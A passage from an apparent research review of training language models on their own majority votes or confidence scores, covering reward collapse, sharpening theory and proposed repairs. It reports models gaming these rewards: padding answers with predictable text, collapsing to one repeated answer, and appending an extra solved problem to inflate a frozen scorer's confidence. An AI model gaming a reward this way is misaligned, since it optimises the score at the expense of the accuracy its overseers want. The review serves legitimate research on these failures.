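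Training about doubled the model's accuracy at its peak, whichever set it trained on. With the MATH and AIME sets, peak accuracy matched that of training on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed in the MATH run when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

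When the model collapsed, the proxy reward and the model's distance from its original version both rose suddenly. After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem, which is enough to earn the full reward from a vote.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that early stopping can preserve peak performance, and suggest using a small validation set with true answers to find the peak. This takes much less work than labelling 17,398 problems, but it still requires some true answers.

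The size of the training set seems to explain much of the difference from TTRL. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO, for 600 steps each. The runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, 32 problems never led to collapse and 512 always did. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems with small, local changes, while a large set changes its behaviour more generally. In support of this, the trained model's measured distance from the original was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. The AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems. MATH-500 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it.

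### Confidence in place of votes

A vote needs answers that match, but a confidence score needs only the probabilities that the model assigns while writing a response, so it can be computed for an essay as easily as for a sum. Let p_t be the model's probability distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens at position t, y_t the token it actually drew, and T the length of the response. Four confidence rewards are common:

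$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

$$r_{\text{token entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

$$r_{\text{log-probability}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{probability}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely. The token-entropy reward is highest when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token. The log-probability reward, which the literature often calls trajectory-level entropy, uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model drew. Its average over the possible draws of one token is the negative of the entropy, so the two rewards tend to behave alike. The probability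 reward multiplies the token probabilities without correcting for length.

None of these formulas includes the correct answer, so each can give a high score for something other than correctness, in its own way. For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. One distribution gives 91% to a single token and 3% to each of the others. Another gives 49.9% to each of two tokens and 0.1% to each of the other two. The entropies are 0.40 and 0.71, so the entropy reward is higher for the first. Self-certainty is 1.27 for the first and 2.42 for the second, even though the second splits almost all the probability evenly between two tokens. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so a model can raise it by making unlikely tokens even less likely, without choosing between the likely ones.

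The other rewards depend on the answer's length. A careless answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.35. A careful derivation of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of 0.13, so the careless answer gets the higher probability reward. Averaging the log-probabilities reverses the order, because the derivation averages −0.010 and the careless answer −0.105. But if the model pads the careless answer with 200 repeated tokens that it predicts with probability 0.999, that answer's average rises to −0.006, which is higher than the derivation's.

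In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared three rewards.

| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 8.6% |
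| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty was slightly worse in mathematics but helped with programming, which was not part of the training. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It scored so low before training because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, which suggests that much of the gain came from the model using what it already knew. It probably did not learn arithmetic from its own confidence.

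*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same when comparing rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, mostly because the models followed instructions better, and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. As accuracy fell, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often introduce a check or a change of direction, and the model is usually uncertain just before them, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception to the decline and improved throughout training.

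Zhao and colleagues had seen a different failure when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty. Around step 100, the policy began to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. This raised the average confidence but made the responses much longer and ruined their accuracy. It did not happen when the current policy calculated its own self-certainty, so they concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation.

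Later evidence contradicts that conclusion. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor. All three improved early and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero while self-certainty rose.

### Five rewards on one model

These studies used different models and settings, so it is hard to tell whether one reward is safer than another. He et al. compared the majority vote and the four confidence rewards on the same model (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) and DAPO problems, tuning the settings for each reward separately. All five rewards produced an early gain and then a decline, as already seen with the majority vote.

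| Reward | What raises it besides correctness | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving one answer more often | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Ruling out unlikely tokens | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Adding predictable text | Repetition |
| Log-probability, averaged | Adding predictable text | Repetition |
| Probability | Writing less | Very short responses |

Training was most stable with majority vote and self-certainty as rewards, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the data. He et al. point out that the vote depends only on final answers, so a model can't raise it by changing the wording around them. Dividing the log of the probability by the response length would probably stop responses from getting shorter, but this gives the log-probability reward, which led to repetition.

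He and colleagues also varied the temperature, the number of samples, the batch size and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Some changes delayed the decline considerably, but almost none prevented it. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They take this as evidence of a basic limit, because all five rewards concentrate probability on answers the model already preferred, an effect known as sharpening. The comparison covers one small model, and its 1,000 steps can't be compared directly with the 20 steps in *No Free Lunch*, since batch sizes and other settings differed.

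### Repairs to the vote

A wrong answer can win a majority vote by chance or because it is the model's most probable answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Errors of the second kind generally can't be detected without outside information, so the paper's method addresses only chance errors, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

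Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to correct the model's preference as well, by voting in two stages. The model first answers as usual. A temporary copy then takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens it was most confident about, and answers the same question again. If an answer has a share p₀ of the first set and p₁ of the second, its score is the harmonic mean

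$$S=\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

which is low if either share is low. The answer with the highest score becomes the pseudo-label.

In the first set of eight samples, 10 appears three times and 12 appears twice. If the copy gives 10 once and 12 twice, 10 scores 0.19 and 12 scores 0.25, so the correct answer, 12, wins. Responses ending in 12 get a reward of 1, and those ending in 10 get 0.5 because 10 won the ordinary vote. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +1.44 for 12, +0.16 for 10 and −1.12 for the others. But the correction depends on the wrong answer losing enough votes in the copy for its score to fall below the right answer's. If the copy gives 10 twice instead of once, 10 scores 0.30 and wins. *Dual Consensus* acknowledges that the method fails when the same wrong answer leads in both sets.

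The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Model | Majority vote | Two-stage vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

Most of this improvement seems to come from something other than the two-stage vote. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 56.3% with Qwen3-8B-Base, and replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary vote lowered this only to 56.0%. The method also trains on the copy's responses only when recent answers have mostly agreed, and removing that rule had a larger effect, lowering the average to 53.4%.

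Another fix is to reward every answer, not only the most common one. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, base each answer's reward on its share of the samples. In the group of eight, a response ending in 10 would get 0.375, one ending in 12 would get 0.25, and each of the others would get 0.125. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct responses, which end in 12, have an advantage of zero, and training no longer discourages them but doesn't reinforce them either.

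The method also uses confidence by dividing the number of samples with each answer by the average token entropy of the responses that gave it, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If three samples answer 10 with an average entropy of 0.4 and two answer 12 with an average entropy of 0.2, the weights before rescaling are 3/0.4 = 7.5 and 2/0.2 = 10, so the correct answer, 12, leads. The method gives a bonus to rare but confident answers and uses a threshold to remove the rarest ones. These steps help only if the correct minority is more confident than the wrong majority.

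On five benchmarks, this method raised the average from 39.6% with plain TTRL to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 46.6% to 48.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. These averages are calculated from the individual scores in the paper, because its printed averages are about two points higher throughout. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 15.8% to 19.8%. The paper describes this as a relative improvement of 25.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is a little more than one problem.

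A more cautious approach gives fewer positive labels. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only if agreement on it is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong so that the model can rule them out. With a threshold of one half, no answer in the group of eight would get a positive label, which avoids reinforcing 10 but doesn't reinforce 12 either.

*MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most of these repairs still rely on how often the model gives an answer, either to choose the label or to decide how much to trust it. It also points out that a question can have several correct answers, a problem the repairs do not address. For example, if the task is to find an integer whose square is 9, a vote will reward either 3 or −3 and penalise the other.

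### Agreement among intermediate steps

Final answers contain little of what a model writes, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, look for evidence in the steps before them. Their method, CoVo, stops at each point in a response and calculates how likely the model would be to give each of the candidate answers if it had to answer there. For the reasoning so far, sᵢ, and a candidate answer y, the distance is

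$$d(s_i,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log\pi\big(y_j\mid s_i,\,y_{<j}\big)$$

where π is the model's probability for the next token. A smaller distance means a more likely answer. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, responses with correct answers tended to approach their own answer early and stay near it, while wrong responses wavered for longer.

CoVo summarises this in two numbers. Consistency is the share of points at which the response's own final answer is the closest candidate. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another candidate was closer, divided by the number of points. For example, if a response ending in 12 has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is closer only at points 0 and 1, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.1.

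All G responses with the same final answer then share one reward:

$$r=\frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}\text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos\text{Vol}_i,\ \sin\text{Vol}_i\big)\right\|$$

The reward is an average, so an answer gains nothing from being common. In the example, the two responses ending in 12, the correct answer, might have consistencies of 0.8 and 0.7, and the three ending in 10 might have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If volatility is equal within each group, the reward is 0.75 for 12 and 0.40 for 10, so the correct answer earns more even though fewer responses gave it. A separate bonus for improbable steps is meant to keep the responses varied.

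Oddly, however, volatility lowers a group's reward under this formula only when it differs between responses. This is because the length of a sum of vectors depends on the angles between them, not on their overall direction. A group whose responses all settle on their answers late therefore gets the same reward as one whose responses all settle early, if their consistency is the same.

Training with CoVo brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true answers and 47.0% before training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, up from 65.4% with worked examples in the prompt and better than it did when trained with true answers. On these models, CoVo therefore comes close to training with an answer key, but the key itself added little. CoVo still needs short final answers that a program can group, so it would not work for essays.

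### Repairs to confidence rewards

Lu and colleagues attribute part of Intuitor's decline to its averaging of self-certainty across all the tokens in a response. They ranked each response's tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded for self-certainty on a different part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens led to quick gains followed by a large decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement.

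Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares responses at several levels of this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if it is more certain at enough levels, and a response gets a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Padding a response with predictable text raises its average confidence but leaves its least certain tokens unchanged, so padding should be less effective at raising the reward under SIF than under a reward based on average confidence. The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH.

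| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The results for SIF come from the end of training, while those for the other methods come from whichever checkpoint had the highest validation accuracy. This favours the other methods, but SIF still beats plain self-certainty on all three models. It also beats training with true answers on both Qwen models, which is harder to interpret. A confidence score can't identify correct answers more accurately than the answer key, so either SIF helps these models in some other way or the training with true answers was not as good as it could have been. On Llama, both training with true answers and the plain majority vote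 did better than SIF.

Taking the confidence score from a different model avoids rewarding a policy for its own certainty. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward each token by its log-probability under a separate, frozen model, the verifier, so responses that are more predictable to the verifier score higher. They trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests, with a larger Gemma model as the verifier. Two other language models then compared the trained models' responses to 805 prompts with their responses from before training.

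The judges preferred the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to the original in 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no improvement. Training with a reward based on the model's own entropy gave 58.0%, but Gorbett and Shirazi list among their limitations that they did not run such a baseline directly, so this comparison needs confirmation. In another test, using the model as its own verifier gave 63.0%, compared with 70.0% for the best verifier from another family and 55.8% for one with random weights. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained much less, with win rates of 52.5% and 53.3% over their original versions. Gorbett and Shirazi describe one trained model as matching a version trained on preference labels, but the model won only 44.0% of comparisons with that version.

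Some of the improvement probably comes from imitation. Raising a response's probability under the verifier makes the policy write more like the verifier, which helps if the verifier is the better model. But this gives the policy no obvious way to surpass the verifier, and a mistake that the verifier shares will earn a high reward. A conventional letter to the landlord could score well even if it left out the date. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they did not test long training runs. In a long run, the policy might learn to exploit the frozen verifier, as Zhao and colleagues' policy exploited its frozen scorer. Other methods try to prevent this by training the verifier alongside the policy.

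## Whether a model can learn from its own signals

Training a model on its own votes or confidence usually raises accuracy for a while and then lowers it, and researchers disagree about why. According to He and colleagues, these rewards can only strengthen preferences the model already has, so the gains must run out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang reply that a model learns from many questions at once, and that the errors in its votes on different questions largely cancel. Someone without an answer key can only stop training early if the first argument is right, but might prolong the gains by choosing better questions if the second is.

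### The sharpening argument

The argument starts with a single question and the majority vote as the reward. In round k of training, the model gives its most common answer with probability pₖ. He and colleagues ask which new policy would earn the most reward after a penalty of β times its distance from the policy at the start of the round. Changing the balance between responses with the same final answer would add to the penalty without earning more reward, so the best policy leaves that balance alone. This leaves only the new probability p of the majority answer to choose, and the best choice maximises

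$$p-\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_k}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_k}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. An answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three rounds, or probabilities of 64%, 83% and 93%. If this answer is wrong and the correct one started at 35%, the correct one falls to 4% after three rounds, because the other answers split the remaining probability in their original proportions.

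To analyze repeated rounds, He and colleagues also assume that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that each update raises its probability, pₖ. Under their theorem, pₖ then approaches 1 geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). The final policy produces only responses that end in the original majority answer, with the same relative probabilities as before training. Whether training helps on a question would then depend entirely on whether the most common answer was right at the start.

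### How much the proof establishes

The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability can rise at every update and still stall, for example by going from 40% to 45%, 47.5% and 48.75% on its way to 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. If that fraction is η, and α stands for e^(1/β), the probability left for all other answers shrinks by the factor

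$$\frac{1-p_{k+1}}{1-p_k}=1-\eta\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}$$

As pₖ nears 1, this factor approaches 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which equals the rate in the theorem only if η = 1. With β = 1 and pₖ close to 1, each full update leaves about 37% of the remaining probability, while an update that goes a tenth of the way (η = 0.1) leaves 94%. Starting from 40%, it takes 11 of these smaller updates to match one full update. Partial updates still lead to certainty, but the theorem's rate requires full updates, as stated in the appendix. The appendix also uses the slower rate for partial updates as an upper bound on the factor at every step, although the factor only falls to that value as pₖ approaches 1.

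The derivation also measures distance from the latest policy, which changes every round, whereas GRPO's usual penalty measures distance from a fixed model. With β = 1, that penalty would hold the answer's probability at 64% however long training ran. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, so the probability could keep rising. But without a penalty, e^(1/β) has no finite value, and the theorem doesn't predict how fast the probability rises. When they did add a penalty, they set β to 0.005, which is weak enough to allow almost complete certainty, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

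The more important assumption is that the majority answer never changes. This is reasonable if the vote is large. For questions with two possible answers, Wang et al. show that a vote of m samples misses the model's preferred answer with probability at most exp(−2md²), where d is how far that answer's probability is from one half. If the model prefers an answer 60% of the time, the chance of a miss is at most 27% with 65 samples and about one in a billion with 1,025. He et al. normally drew 8 samples per question, so the majority answer could easily change from one step to the next.

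They tested the assumption under easier conditions, by training on each of four problems separately with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. But in ordinary training, updates on other questions can also change the answer to a given question, and the theorem doesn't account for this. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that most repairs to majority voting treat wrong labels as fixed and ignore how they develop during training.

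For confidence rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. It applies to any reward that is higher for responses to which the model assigns a higher probability, since raising a response's probability then maintains or raises its reward. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, because it can be high for an improbable response, and they say it needs a separate analysis.

### Training on one problem at a time

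To see sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one problem per run. The reward was the average log-probability of the response, so these runs test the general idea of sharpening, not the theorem about votes. The researchers tracked the model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 runs, training made the model more confident in this answer without changing whether it was correct. In two others the answer went from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct, even though the default answer was not.

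They then chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and again trained on each separately. Training made the model more confident in its errors on these problems, but corrected its answers to two others. He and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, which they say helps on any question where confidence matches correctness. Those two problems had also improved in the earlier runs, so they were favourable cases. Even so, training on one question changed the answer to another, which cannot happen if each question is sharpened in isolation.

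Sharpening alone also can't explain why a model trained on its own votes can beat the original model's majority vote. He and colleagues confirmed this with much larger votes on a set of competition problems. A vote of 1,024 samples from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while a single sample from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. He and colleagues conclude that training genuinely improved the models, although their main argument is that such rewards amplify existing preferences instead of adding knowledge.

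### Many problems or many visits

The experiments by He and colleagues with training sets of different sizes also involve effects between questions. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so a larger set also meant training on each problem fewer times.

| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
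| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

A model can therefore collapse on problems it has barely seen and stay stable on ones it has seen hundreds of times. Small sets may be stable for a simpler reason than the local changes that He and colleagues suggest. With 32 problems, the samples soon agreed on nearly every answer. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every sample gets the same reward, so training may have nearly stopped before it could do any damage.

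Training on small sets was stable even when the votes were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 training problems on which a vote of 64 samples from the original model gave a wrong answer with more than 40% agreement. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes used for training were right, and after step 100 none were. The model learned the wrong answers to these problems, but its accuracy still rose on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

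That so few problems were enough is less surprising. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight problems, using correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500 by the time its training reward levelled off, and a run with 2,048 problems did about equally well at that point on tests of the same kind. Early training seems to depend more on what the model can already do than on what the problems contain. That would help explain why wrong labels did so little harm, but Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, and He and colleagues did not test such rewards on their 32 problems.

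### Collapse time as a predictor

How long a model trains before it collapses may indicate how much it would gain from training with an answer key. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which happens when the model gives the same wrong answer to a question nearly every time.

They measured the Model Collapse Step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, and separately trained each model with true answers. Models that took longer to collapse when trained on votes improved more on the 2024 AIME when trained with true answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training. Because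 the test covered only seven models from three families, some of the correlation may reflect general differences between the families.

He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers, but reward accuracy can't be measured without them. Someone without an answer key could check whether the vote becomes nearly unanimous, but that would be a different test, since the vote can also become unanimous when the model is right.

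Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference between model families when training with true answers. On eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. The researchers conclude that models which reach a high training reward quickly are mostly memorising answers. These models' reasoning also often failed to support their final answers. Further pretraining on mathematics, combined with training on written-out reasoning, made a Llama model learn more like Qwen, so the difference seems to come from earlier training rather than architecture.

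### Why wrong votes can cancel

The theorem treats each question separately, but a training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one set of parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet they calculated that the combined update would raise expected accuracy on 82% of those questions, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

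To describe the effect of these labels, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the update that true answers would give on the same responses. They write

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E$$

where E is at right angles to the gold update. The number s is the shrinkage, or the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of the gold update is the misdirection R. Suppose the gold update moves the model 10 units in one direction, and the vote moves it 9 units in that direction and 3 units sideways. Shrinkage is then 0.1 and misdirection is 0.3. Shrinkage only makes the step smaller, but misdirection changes where the model goes.

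Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. If 100 questions each contribute one unit in the same direction, their sum is 100 units long. If they each contribute one unit in unrelated directions, the sum is only about 10 units long, the square root of 100. For a batch of B questions in which a fraction f have wrong votes,

$$R^2=f\,\frac{n_e^2}{n_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(fB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

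Here nₑ and n_g are the typical sizes of a question's error and its gold update, ρₑ is the average alignment between two questions' errors, and ρ_g is the average alignment between two questions' gold updates. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, nₑ and n_g are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, misdirection is 0.22 with 256 questions per batch and 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the gold updates, misdirection is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.30 with 10,000.

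In Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment between gold updates was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right. The alignment between vote errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. Even an alignment of 0.022 is enough for the shared part of the gold updates to outgrow the rest once a batch contains about 50 questions. The shared part may consist of habits that help on many problems, such as finishing a calculation before answering.

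### Measuring the direction of an update

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two updates from true answers on different sets of questions already disagree, with cosines of 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model and the number of questions. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by splitting the questions into halves and calculating

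$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where X compares votes on one half with true answers on the other, Y compares true answers with true answers, and Z compares votes with votes. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values are 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so c is 0.997. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the estimates lie between 0.997 and 1.013, where values above 1 are sampling error. On average, then, votes and true answers push these models in nearly the same direction. The measurements are less precise for the Llama models. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct extends down to 0.92, which would be an angle of about 23 degrees.

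The comparison leaves out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because rewards based on true answers produce no update there. Rewards based on votes often still do, and on questions the model never gets right, they can only reinforce wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine fell only from 0.999 to 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors also seem mostly unrelated, though they make each update noisier.

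Wilson and colleagues also deliberately flipped some of the rewards based on the true answers. If each reward has a 20% chance of being flipped, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct responses still earn more, so the average update keeps its direction. They compared these random flips with a rule, applied to every question, that flipped the same share of rewards by taking them from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows these and other rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

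| Reward | Rewards that disagree with the key | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

Errors that followed the shared rule nearly destroyed the direction, while the same number of random flips left it intact. Self-certainty favours the same kind of response on every question, which suggests why training on confidence can be riskier than training on votes. After a correction for response length, the cosine for self-certainty was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

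### Same direction, different results

Although the updates agree this closely, training on true answers gave a better model than training on votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each, on the same sequence of problems, and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. Votes raised maj@64 from 0.747 to 0.772, while true answers raised it to 0.845. An earlier comparison on the hardest problems showed no clear benefit from doubling the number of questions per batch, so noise within single updates probably didn't cause the gap.

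The gap was much smaller for single samples. Training on votes raised their accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. Training on votes thus achieved nine tenths of the gain that true answers gave in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Sharpening would produce roughly this pattern, because it brings single samples closer to the majority answer without changing that answer.

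It doesn't explain the whole result, however. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a correct one, compared with 7% when Wilson and colleagues drew new samples from the trained model. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the model must have improved on them by training on others.

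Even if random errors cancel within an update, a model may not be able to train on them for long. Rahman and colleagues trained models on questions with true answers, but deliberately replaced some of those labels with wrong ones. Test results got worse for Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles once at least half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward rose almost as well with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that it memorised the wrong ones.

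### Short runs and repeated questions

The two sides studied runs of very different lengths. Wilson et al. trained for 26 steps of 256 questions each, on a set of 29,000, so the model trained on less than a quarter of the questions and never repeated one. He et al. ran their set-size experiments for 600 steps and their longest run for over 1,000. He et al. also found that votes matched true answers early in training, so the cosines near 1 are consistent with their runs before the decline. Wilson et al. report that the randomness of their model's output rose sharply after step 15 of the vote run, but they don't analyse the steps after that.

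Batch size may matter too. The set-size runs used 32 questions per step with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the same model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gold update dominates only above 43 questions. Unrelated errors would still average out over successive steps, but a batch of 32 leaves more noise in each step than a larger batch would.

The two papers seem to disagree directly about repeating questions. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fall further behind true answers when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate, so they recommend fresh and varied questions. He and colleagues found that training on 32 questions 600 times each was safe, while training on 16,384 questions about once each led to collapse. Separating errors on the training questions from errors elsewhere resolves part of the conflict. In the run with 32 wrong votes, errors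 became permanent on the training questions, as Wilson and colleagues would expect, but did not spread. The collapse on fresh questions is harder to explain by Wilson and colleagues' account, unless initially unrelated errors later come to share a direction.

Their own data show a slight sign of this. Between steps 3 and 11 of the vote run, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, far below the 0.400 for gold updates but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. The total error also grew slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors. Nine steps are too few to show whether the error would eventually overwhelm the useful part of the updates.

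### A push shared by every question

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for why larger sets collapse. In its mathematical model, each question has its own parameter, and all questions share another that moves their answers the same way. The shared parameter could represent a language model's preference for a particular number or for short answers. With N questions, each question's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal over a given number of steps, while the shared parameter gets all of it.

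The model takes longer to settle on answers when there are many questions, which gives a small random shift shared across the questions time to grow until it changes answers throughout the set. With few questions, the model settles quickly, and such a shift then has little effect. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and votes of three samples, the shift grows while the leading answers have probabilities below about 79%. Halving the strength of the shared parameter roughly quadruples the number of questions needed for collapse.

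Ding tested this on a very small network that learned to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed when trained on its own votes. Restoring the direction made the network collapse, and it collapsed more often when the direction was stronger. But Ding's best predictions of collapse, made from the network before training, were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding has not tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

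If the theory holds for language models, it would explain why training repeatedly on a small set of questions is safe, and how errors that look unrelated in the first training steps could later become correlated. He et al. would then be right that long training on votes fails, but the cause would be a preference that spreads from one question to another, which their theorem doesn't describe.

### What would settle the question

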